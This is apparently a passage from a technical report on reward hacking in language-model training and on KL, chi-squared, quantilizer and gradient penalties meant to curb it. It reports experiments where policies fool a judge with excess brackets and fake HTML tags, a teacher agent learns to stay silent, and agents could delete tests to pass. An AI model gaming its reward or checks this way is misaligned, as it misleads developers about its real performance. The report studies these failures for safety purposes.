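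This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. It is weaker evidence that KL penalties are safe, because earlier experiments had already shown the true reward falling under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true reward caused the fall. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences works as well as it does.

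A designer can also remove the heavy tail by clipping the reward to a fixed range. This is harmless if the extreme values are mostly errors, but it can give a stock-trading agent the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Clipping also doesn't limit the damage when the KL coefficient is small, because the penalty then barely restricts the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the coefficient of 0.001 used to train some reasoning models, the penalty allows an action's probability to rise by a factor of up to $e^{1000}$.

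### A default that only predicts trusted people

In the cases so far, the default was trustworthy. A language model's default, however, is usually another model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping an agent close to such a predictor does not keep it close to how those people behave.

Suppose the people never delete a database, but the predictor gives deletion a probability of one in a million. The predictor is almost perfect, since the KL from the people to the predictor is only 0.000001. An agent that deletes the database 1% of the time has a KL of 0.08 from the predictor, but its KL from the people is infinite. A small KL from the predictor therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL from the people, even when the predictor is very accurate.

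A careful predictor can't avoid giving some probability to things people would never do, because it has seen only a finite record of their behaviour. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. It considers every computer program that might have produced the record, and gives a program of $L$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-L}$. The argument then has four steps:

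1. Take any program that predicts the people well, and pick a simple event that has never happened.
2. Add an instruction to the program: once the event happens, pursue high reward by any means. Let the instruction be $\Delta$ bits long.
3. The old and new programs make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other. The new program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the old one's weight.
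4. When the event happens, the predictor therefore gives a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to the reward-seeking behaviour. An agent that switches to this behaviour has a KL of at most about $0.69\,\Delta$ from the predictor over its whole remaining life.

If the instruction took 20 bits, the total KL would be about 14 nats. A real instruction would be longer, but its length wouldn't depend on how long the agent runs. Most of the KL comes at the start, because once the new behaviour has appeared, the predictor assigns a higher probability to its continuing.

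The instruction is short if both the event and the reward function are simple to describe. "Maximise the sum of the rewards" is very simple, even if the resulting behaviour is elaborate. More training data helps only by including simple events that had never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

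The conclusion that this is dangerous also assumes that near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour and that the agent is capable enough to find that behaviour. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, so experiments are needed to determine whether real language models behave similarly.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral writes the student's lines and is also the agent's default policy. The reward measures how positive the student's replies sound. A fixed penalty either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, so Cohen and colleagues built a hard limit on total KL into the agent's network. The limit for a 256-token conversation was 10 in some runs and 20 in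 others.

The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to produce a silent student, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence. With a KL limit of 20, or about 0.08 per token, the agent could stay silent in most turns and also drop the blank lines between turns, which left room for more rewards.

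GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with agents limited to a total KL of 10, and in 89% of comparisons with agents limited to 20. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the KL per token was lower, but the teacher was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers watch the total KL instead of the KL per token.

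A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the default does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing, as the agent did, to a student who wrote, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral, its default.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch a predictor into a simple, unusual pattern while keeping the KL divergence low. It doesn't show that the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. There were also few runs. Three used the limit of 20 and four used the limit of 10, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of those four because the agent had learned too little.

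### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL divergence but changing the default to a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.5% and 0, the imitator gives it 0. An agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can never take that action.

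Unlike a Bayesian predictor, which permits anything it can't rule out, the pessimistic imitator permits only actions that every plausible model allows. If the set of plausible models contains the true one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people it imitates do. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so any upper limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the people.

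The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. Requests must therefore become rare, though they could still be numerous. If the probability fell like $1/\sqrt t$, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

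Nobody has built this imitator for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues regard a practical approximation as an open problem. To contain the true model with high probability, the set must include models with extremely small weights, and the more models it includes, the more often they disagree. A handful of separately trained networks would be feasible, but they could all be wrong in the same cases. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also accept that preventing inhuman behaviour may sacrifice some superhuman performance.

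### What stronger distances bound

Changing the distance is easier, because the designer can keep the existing default. Distances differ in how they treat the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, which determines how strong an assumption about the reward error is needed for a limit on the distance to also limit what the agent gains from that error.

| Distance | Value in the database example | What the reward error needs |
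|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | A maximum size |
| KL | 0.08 | Light tails |
| Chi-squared | 100 | Finite variance |
| Largest probability ratio | 10,000 | Finite average size |

A limit on total variation distance is the weakest constraint. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy reward, even if the default perfectly imitates a trusted person. A KL limit at least prevents the agent from taking actions to which the default gives zero probability.

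Chi-squared works for the error in the earlier table, which has a tail of $1/t^3$ and therefore a finite variance. It fails for an error with a tail of $1/t^{1.5}$, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. With that tail, raising the probability of exceeding $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ to $10/t$ gives a chi-squared of only 0.1, and a larger $t$ makes it even smaller. The guarantee in Theorem 5.1 also assumes that both rewards have finite variances.

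*Rényi divergences* connect these distances in a single family:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big].$$

The Rényi divergence approaches KL as its order $\alpha$ approaches 1. At order 2 it is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio. In the database example, the three values are 0.08, 4.6 and 9.2. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting the Rényi divergence bounds the reward gain for a large class of heavy-tailed rewards where limiting KL does not. These are rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$.

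Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a chi-squared penalty to address a more ordinary source of error, a reward learned from too few human comparisons. Their method modifies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best KL-penalised policy and uses $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ in place of the reward. Their version, chi-squared preference optimisation, replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ with $\pi/\pi_0+\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, which corresponds to a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence (as this report defines it) plus the KL.

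For rewards between 0 and $R$, the combined penalty limits the probability ratio to roughly $1+R/\lambda$, whereas KL alone allows about $e^{R/\lambda}$. Suppose the proxy wrongly gives a reward of 1 to a one-in-a-million action and 0 to everything else. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the action's probability can rise to 2.2% under the KL penalty, but only to about nine in a million under the combined penalty.

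Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four actions. A safe action has a true reward of 0.5, and the default takes it half the time. Of two rare actions, one is worth 1 and the other 0. The fourth action is worth 0 and takes up the remaining probability. With 1,000 comparisons and a default probability of 0.05% for each rare action, there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data. The learned reward may then have the two the wrong way round, which gives the following results:

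| Penalty | Safe action | Overrated action | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default policy) | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL, coefficient 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL, coefficient 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared plus KL, coefficient 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

A well-chosen KL coefficient avoids most of the loss in this case, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't easily find it. Huang and colleagues also show that, as data accumulates, the remaining loss shrinks exponentially more slowly with even the best KL coefficient than with their own method. The best coefficient for their method also depends on unknown quantities. In their summarisation tests, its advantage over DPO was clearest when the penalty was weak or training was long.

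### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits the largest probability ratio directly. It ranks the default's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their default probabilities, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the default. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to agents that maximise a goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

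With $q=0.01$, the agent picks from the top 1%, and the chance of deleting the database rises from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. The KL of this quantilizer from the default is about 4.6, but a KL limit of 4.6 would also allow a policy that deletes the database 38% of the time.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee. If the true reward is the proxy minus a hidden harm that is never negative, and the default's average hidden harm is at most $k$, then the quantilizer's is at most $k/q$. Under these assumptions, no other method limited to actions the default also takes has a better guarantee.

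The guarantee fails if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits. The default's average hidden harm might then be low only because large benefits offset large harms, and the quantilizer could choose the harmful actions without the beneficial ones. Carey proves that only plain imitation has a guarantee in that case. In his three simulated tasks, quantilizers always earned more true reward than agents that maximised the proxy. They clearly beat imitation only on a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse on a car and a pinball game, even though pinball was the one task where the guarantee applied.

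A bound on harm also doesn't guarantee improvement over the default. A quantilizer picks from the top fraction of actions by proxy reward, which amounts to requiring the proxy to exceed a threshold. Kwa and colleagues analyse this case separately and prove that if the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with it, the average true reward returns to the default's level as the threshold rises. A very selective quantilizer then mostly picks actions whose proxy reward is high because of error. If harmful actions make up exactly the top 1% by proxy reward, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ always takes one.

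*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and Cohen and colleagues' argument about this applies to quantilizers too. A ratio cap makes a predictor's strange possibilities much harder to exploit. If the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 22,000 to the teacher being silent, a cap of 100 keeps the agent's probability of silence below 0.5%, whereas a KL limit of 10 lets the agent be silent every time. But the cap only limits harm to a multiple of the predictor's probability of it, which may be larger than the trusted people's, so it can't guarantee that the agent never does what they would never do.

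### Rare solutions and rare disasters

Stronger distances block improvements as well as disasters, because they depend on how rare a behaviour was, whether that behaviour is writing a correct proof or deleting a database. In the earlier example of a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a KL of 6.9 was enough for it to succeed every time. A chi-squared limit of 100 allows it to succeed at most 32% of the time, and a ratio cap of 100 at most 10%.

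*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation would not be a cost-effective safeguard, because it would restrict all of an agent's planning and would probably reduce performance significantly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL was still developers' most popular choice as of 2026, and alternatives often disappeared by the next model in the same line of research. KL may be good enough for present rewards, or developers may value simplicity more than protection against failures they rarely observe.

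An agent also has to find a rare action before it can learn to prefer it, which gives some protection. An action with a one-in-a-million chance per run has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million runs. This protection weakens with more training, and it is much weaker for behaviour that the agent can reach gradually. For example, the teacher in the Mixtral experiment could learn to stay silent one empty reply at a time.

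### Comparing states instead of actions

Kwa and colleagues note that heavy-tailed rewards remain a problem when KL is applied to visited states, because their construction needs only a default distribution and a reward with a heavy tail. If the default spends a millionth of its time in a state and the trained policy spends 1%, the KL is again 0.08. For a language model that writes a single response, comparing states can't help, because the two penalties are equal.

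In many-step tasks, chi-squared penalties and ratio caps work better when applied to state visits or whole runs instead of individual actions. A policy that at most doubles the probability of each action can still make a particular sequence of 20 actions about a million times more likely. A cap on the ratio of state-visit frequencies, or on the probability ratio for the whole run, prevents this.

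The predictive default is still a problem under a state-visitation penalty if the designer obtains the default's visits by running the predictor. The predictor still includes the reward-seeking program, so its possible futures include the states that program leads to. If each state records the full history, the KL between the agent's and the default's visits over the agent's remaining life has the same upper limit of about $0.69\,\Delta$. If states record less, the KL cannot be larger.

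A designer could use a visitation penalty without a predictor, because a discriminator needs only samples. It could compare the agent's visits directly with records of what trusted people did. The discriminator would then detect states those people never reached, even if a predictor assigned them nonzero probability. But after an unprecedented event, every state is missing from the records, so the penalty is about the same whether the agent behaves well or badly.

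## Do these penalties stop reward hacking in experiments?

Designers normally can't observe the true reward, so experimenters choose a second reward, hide it from the agent and treat it as the true one. This second reward might be a hand-written formula or a stronger reward model, and the results depend on how well it represents what people want.

### True reward against distance from the default

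Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design for language models in work that first appeared in 2022. A fixed "gold-standard" reward model took the place of human judges, and its labels trained a proxy reward model. They then optimised a policy against the proxy and tracked its gold score. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the change in gold score with

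$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model's size and training data. The curve rises to a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. If the formula holds that far, a policy that drifts to 7.4 times the best KL loses everything it had gained.

The formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL.

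Gao and colleagues also varied the coefficient of the KL penalty. At a given KL from the initial policy, the gold score was the same whatever the coefficient, but penalised policies earned more proxy reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. The penalty also made the gold score level off sooner, so it acted like early stopping. The researchers set the coefficient to zero in their other experiments.

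Stopping early still helps a designer who can't see the gold score and so doesn't know when it peaks. But a coefficient chosen without knowing the peak may stop training too soon or too late. The experiment also can't distinguish action penalties from visitation penalties, because the two coincide when a model writes a single response.

Later work suggests that results depend on more than the policy's final distance from the default. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed default with one periodically reset to the current policy, using a gold model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. No penalty coefficient with a fixed default matched the gold score achieved with resets, although in theory resets only weaken the penalty. For a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the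 win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%. For one of the four models tested, resets made almost no difference.

### Five environments and six penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues compared action penalties directly with visitation penalties. They used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, a language task, and a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes but can earn more proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. They trained each combination of penalty and coefficient with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at each penalty's best coefficient, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

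| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
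| KL, state-action pairs | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five tasks. The listed training settings for the four non-language tasks include a small entropy bonus, so the "no penalty" row is also weak evidence that such a bonus doesn't prevent reward hacking.

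Glucose control gives the clearest evidence for visitation penalties. Neither action penalty improved on the default, while both state-action visitation penalties closed more than 80% of the gap between the default and training on the true reward. KL and chi-squared performed similarly there, but in the gridworld chi-squared on state-action pairs scored 9.17 and KL scored only 6.86. Both chi-squared visitation penalties in the gridworld beat training on the true reward, so the bottom row isn't a strict upper limit.

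Action penalties worked well in the traffic task. The KL penalty on actions closed 70% of the gap, compared with 84% for the best visitation penalty. The action KL penalty was also easy to tune, since it beat the default at every coefficient across a 40-fold range and varied little between seeds. In the pandemic task, the action penalties left the true reward almost unchanged, but even the best visitation penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap.

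Penalties that compared only states worked poorly in the traffic task. The chi-squared version barely beat the default, perhaps because the rewards depend on more than the state. Liu and colleagues list acceleration in both the proxy and the true reward, and the cars' actions directly affect acceleration. The KL version has a good median of −1.34, but its standard deviation is 22.6. If one run in five blocked the ramp, the spread would be about that large.

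The language task used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. Both penalties prevented the large fall in true reward, but they improved only slightly on the default. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the chi-squared model's responses beat the default's in 52.8% of comparisons in the median run, and the KL model's did so in 51.5%. The penalties differed more in their worst runs, where the chi-squared model won 52.0% of comparisons and the KL model won only 11.9%.

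However, Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test the usual KL penalty on this task. They put the $k_3$ estimator in the loss, which in effect penalises forward KL. Their chi-squared loss has the gradient of half the chi-squared divergence plus that same forward KL. The result therefore shows the benefit of adding chi-squared to a forward KL penalty, but not how chi-squared compares with the reverse KL penalty in the standard theory.

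### Picking the coefficient without seeing the true reward

The table is optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each coefficient by its true reward. Their full results for the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs in glucose control show how much this matters:

| Coefficient | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (thousands) | −127.0 | −93.3 | −55.2 | −47.5 | −50.9 | −113.3 |

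The default scored −72.6, and the chi-squared penalty and KL on state-action pairs each beat that score only across a fivefold range of coefficients. In the language task, chi-squared beat the default across a 100-fold range, while KL did so only for coefficients between 0.025 and 0.08.

A coefficient of 0.05 equals the proxy reward's standard deviation, which should be enough to keep the policy at the default, where the runs started. The poor result at 0.05 must therefore come from the training procedure, for example from errors in the estimated visit frequencies or from the entropy bonus. In practice, increasing the coefficient can make a visitation penalty less safe.

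The best coefficient for state-action chi-squared in traffic, glucose control and the gridworld was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation. Theorem 5.1, which provides the guarantee against reward hacking, gives a coefficient this small only if the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is at least 0.98. If the real correlations were lower, the best results came from penalties too weak for the guarantee to cover. These experiments are good evidence that comparing visits can work, but they don't show that the theorem's coefficient is the right one.

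### When no coefficient works

Tuning a penalty's coefficient can't help if the wrong policy scores highest at every value. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested for this problem in four gridworlds. In each, they trained a default policy in a version where hacking was impossible, an intended policy on the true reward, and a hacking policy on the proxy reward. They then checked whether the intended policy would rank above the other two at any coefficient.

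Let $J$ be a policy's proxy return and $D$ the distance between its visits and the default's. The subscripts $0$, $I$ and $H$ stand for the default, intended and hacking policies. The intended policy outscores the default if

$$J_I-\lambda D_I>J_0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda<\frac{J_I-J_0}{D_I}.$$

It outscores the hacking policy if $J_I-\lambda D_I>J_H-\lambda D_H$. When the hacking policy is further from the default, this means

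$$\lambda>\frac{J_H-J_I}{D_H-D_I}.$$

A suitable coefficient exists only if the lower limit is below the upper limit. On a graph of proxy return against distance from the default, the intended policy must lie above the straight line from the default to the hacking policy. No coefficient works if the hacking policy is closer to the default than the intended policy and earns more proxy reward.

For example, suppose the default earns 10, the intended policy earns 14 at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 5. The coefficient must be below 2 for the intended policy to score higher than the default, and above 5.3 for it to score higher than the hack, so no coefficient works. If the hack were at a distance of 12, any coefficient between 1.6 and 2 would work.

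Opryshko and colleagues estimated the distances from 1,000 runs of each policy. Their trained agents assign a value to each action, and the team turned these values into stochastic policies in two ways. One applied a softmax to the values, and the other chose a random action 5% of the time and the highest-valued action otherwise. The table gives the share of ten seeds for which a suitable coefficient existed.

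| Gridworld | Softmax: $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ / KL | 5% random: $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ / KL |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% / 0% | 60% / 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% / 100% | 40% / 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% / 0% | 30% / 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Nine of the sixteen entries are zero. But the test only ranks three finished policies, and Opryshko and colleagues did not train any agent with the penalty. A safe policy that modestly improves on the default might score higher than all three. Theorem 5.1 guarantees only that the agent won't do worse than the default, so a visitation penalty could fail this test and still prevent reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

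The percentages also depend heavily on how the policies were randomised. In Box Moving, switching from softmax to 5% random actions raised the share from 0% to 60% with chi-squared, while in Absent Supervisor it lowered the share from 100% to 40%. The size of the reward for hacking also matters. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10, but a rock is really worth −1 and a diamond is worth 1. For any finite distances, a large enough bonus for hacking makes the inequality fail.

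Both groups used tomato-watering worlds, with very different results. Laidlaw and colleagues built their default by training on the true reward and then adding a 10% chance of a random action. The agent could improve mainly by making fewer random moves, which barely changes where it goes. Opryshko and colleagues took their default from a different version of the world, and it transferred imperfectly, so a good policy could require larger changes. The inequality explains why larger changes are harder, and it applies well beyond gridworlds. But we can't tell from four small worlds with built-in hacks how often real tasks violate it.

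Opryshko and colleagues propose screening the agent's experience instead of penalising distance. Before learning from a surprising experience, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the experience and one without. It discards the experience if the copy trained on it does worse by the agent's current estimate of return. In the four gridworlds and three robot tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. The method needs initial data free of hacking. In five of the seven tasks, freezing a reward model trained on that data was enough without screening, so much of the protection probably came from the clean data.

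### Performance under the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues' max-min method trains against the worst reward compatible with an assumed correlation. They tested it on the same five tasks as Laidlaw and colleagues, again with five seeds. Max-min policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' visitation-penalty algorithm. Liu and colleagues describe the policies' true reward only as competitive.

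The worst-case result is less impressive because the method was trained to maximise that measure and ORPO wasn't. The measure also excludes trajectories containing state-action pairs the default never visits, because the worst possible reward there has no lower limit, which would make the average meaningless. The worst-case scores therefore omit the kind of behaviour the penalty is most needed to prevent, though Liu and colleagues report the time spent in those pairs separately.

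In a broader and more informative test on traffic and the pandemic, the researchers sampled 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations with the proxy and evaluated the finished policies on all of them. Max-min had the highest average return and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations. However, the sampled rewards still satisfied the method's main assumption, that the true reward correlates with the proxy over the states the default policy visits. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the evaluation used features missing from its training.

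Liu and colleagues also trained ORPO with their longer discriminator schedule, which improved its worst-case return. Laidlaw and colleagues' results may therefore understate how well a visitation penalty works when its estimates are more accurate.

### Penalising steepness instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues replace the distance penalty with *gradient regularisation*, which penalises how steeply the expected proxy reward changes with the model's weights:

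$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\pi,\tilde R)\|^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, not the discount factor. The penalty is based on the assumption that responses with similar meanings should have similar true rewards. If adding a few brackets to an answer greatly raises its score, the proxy reward is probably wrong for one of the two versions. Exploiting such errors tends to produce large gradients, so the penalty favours policies for which the reward changes more gently. It does not limit how far the model moves from the default.

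They estimate the penalty's gradient by recalculating the policy gradient at slightly shifted weights. They reuse the same responses, so this adds little computing time. In one setup, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

They compared this method with a KL penalty on three kinds of reward. A learned reward model scored responses to general instructions, and either a rule-based checker or a language-model judge scored responses to grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives win rates against reference responses for the instruction task and test accuracy for mathematics.

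| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based checker, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based checker, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
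| Model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the learned reward, Ackermann and colleagues used each run's win rate on the training prompts to decide when to stop it early. Runs with the KL penalty still beat runs without it by 4 to 9 percentage points. In this setting, the penalty gave a benefit beyond that of early stopping, unlike in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

The judge was easy to fool even though it was given the correct answer. Without a penalty, policies learned to raise their scores with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, a clear case of reward hacking that the KL penalty prevented. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 20.7%, so its behaviour doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. But the same model reached 52.1% with the rule-based checker, so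 it missed most of the possible improvement when trained with the faulty judge. The KL penalty recovered little of that loss. With the rule-based checker, where there was less to exploit, the penalty lowered the small model's accuracy by 8 points.

Gradient regularisation did best in every row, and the instruction task compared each method at the best strength found in a search. However, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final responses in that task, so the "true" reward may share some of the proxy's biases. The policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and the comparison included neither chi-squared nor visitation penalties. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour errors that are flat instead of sharp. For example, a judge that gives slightly more credit for every extra sentence might never produce a steep gradient.

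### Faulty verifiers

A right-or-wrong verifier can also accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, from September 2026, analyses when training on such a verifier raises the reward while correctness falls. Let $p$ be the share of responses the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. Correct responses then make up $p(1-q)$. This falls while $p$ rises if

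$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 10% to 35%, correctness falls from 54% to 52%.

The share of wrong answers can grow because training changes many responses at once. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted wrong answers even more. As these wrong answers become more common, they also contribute more to later updates, which can reinforce the trend.

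The analysis then proves that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct answers. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, but only one is correct. The training record is the same whichever one it is, so any update that suppresses B helps if A is correct and does harm if B is correct. A KL penalty has the same problem because it depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so it can limit the size of a change but cannot steer it toward the correct answer.

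This is a worst-case result, and the default's probabilities are often informative in practice. The exact best policy under a KL penalty keeps the default's ratio of correct answers to accepted wrong answers, so correct answers can't become less common. But accepted wrong answers become more common too, and a real network may not keep the ratio.

The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted responses for correctness and use the results to correct the updates. In a language-model experiment, correctness had fallen while verifier reward rose, and the audits reversed that fall. The method requires more information about correctness, which a penalty on distance can't provide.

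### What a decisive test would need

None of these experiments tests a visitation penalty on a language agent that uses tools. Laidlaw and colleagues used single responses in their language experiments, and their multi-step tasks involved vehicles, patients, populations and a gridworld robot.

A coding agent would be a suitable subject for an experiment. Its proxy reward could come from visible tests, and its true reward from hidden tests plus human audits of the repository. The task should offer both a hack and a valuable solution that the default rarely finds. Otherwise, a heavy penalty could look successful just by keeping the agent at the default. Experimenters could first train or prompt one honest agent and one hacking agent, measure their distances from the default, and apply the inequality of Opryshko and colleagues. This would show whether any penalty coefficient could separate the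 two agents before a full training run.

The main comparison would be between a KL penalty on actions and visitation penalties on the resulting repository, each with KL and chi-squared. The experiment should also include an entropy bonus, gradient regularisation and an unpenalised run with early stopping. Every method needs the same tuning budget, and the experimenters should choose coefficients without looking at the true reward. For example, they could tune on tasks with known hacks and test on tasks with different hacks.

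Five seeds are too few to detect occasional failures. If a penalty fails in one run out of five, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all succeed, but only a 1% chance that twenty will. The results should also give the worst run, because the median did not show the apparent failure in traffic.

A visitation penalty on repositories also depends on a discriminator that can recognise rare changes. Before training, the experimenters could delete tests from a known fraction of sample repositories and check whether the discriminator detects the deletions. Without this check, they couldn't tell whether an experiment failed because the penalty was wrong in principle or because the discriminator failed to detect the deletions.

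## What staying close costs: reward, variety and retained skills

Even a penalty that prevents reward hacking makes the agent give up some improvements to stay near the default. Designers accept this loss partly to keep things the reward doesn't measure, such as readable reasoning, varied answers and skills from earlier training.

### Why a limit on drift caps the reward

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers read this text to check how a model reached its answer. When only the final answer earns reward, nothing in the reward keeps the working in ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how far it can move from ordinary language in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a paper from October. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer.) They write $P_H(z,y\mid x)$ for the probability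 that a person given prompt $x$ would write reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, and define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_H(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Drift is averaged over what people write, so it is large when the model hardly ever writes things that people often write. The proofs assume that vocabulary and text length are finite, and that people and models give every possible text a nonzero probability. They also assume a slightly noisy answer key, where any answer could be the one marked correct but some are more likely than others.

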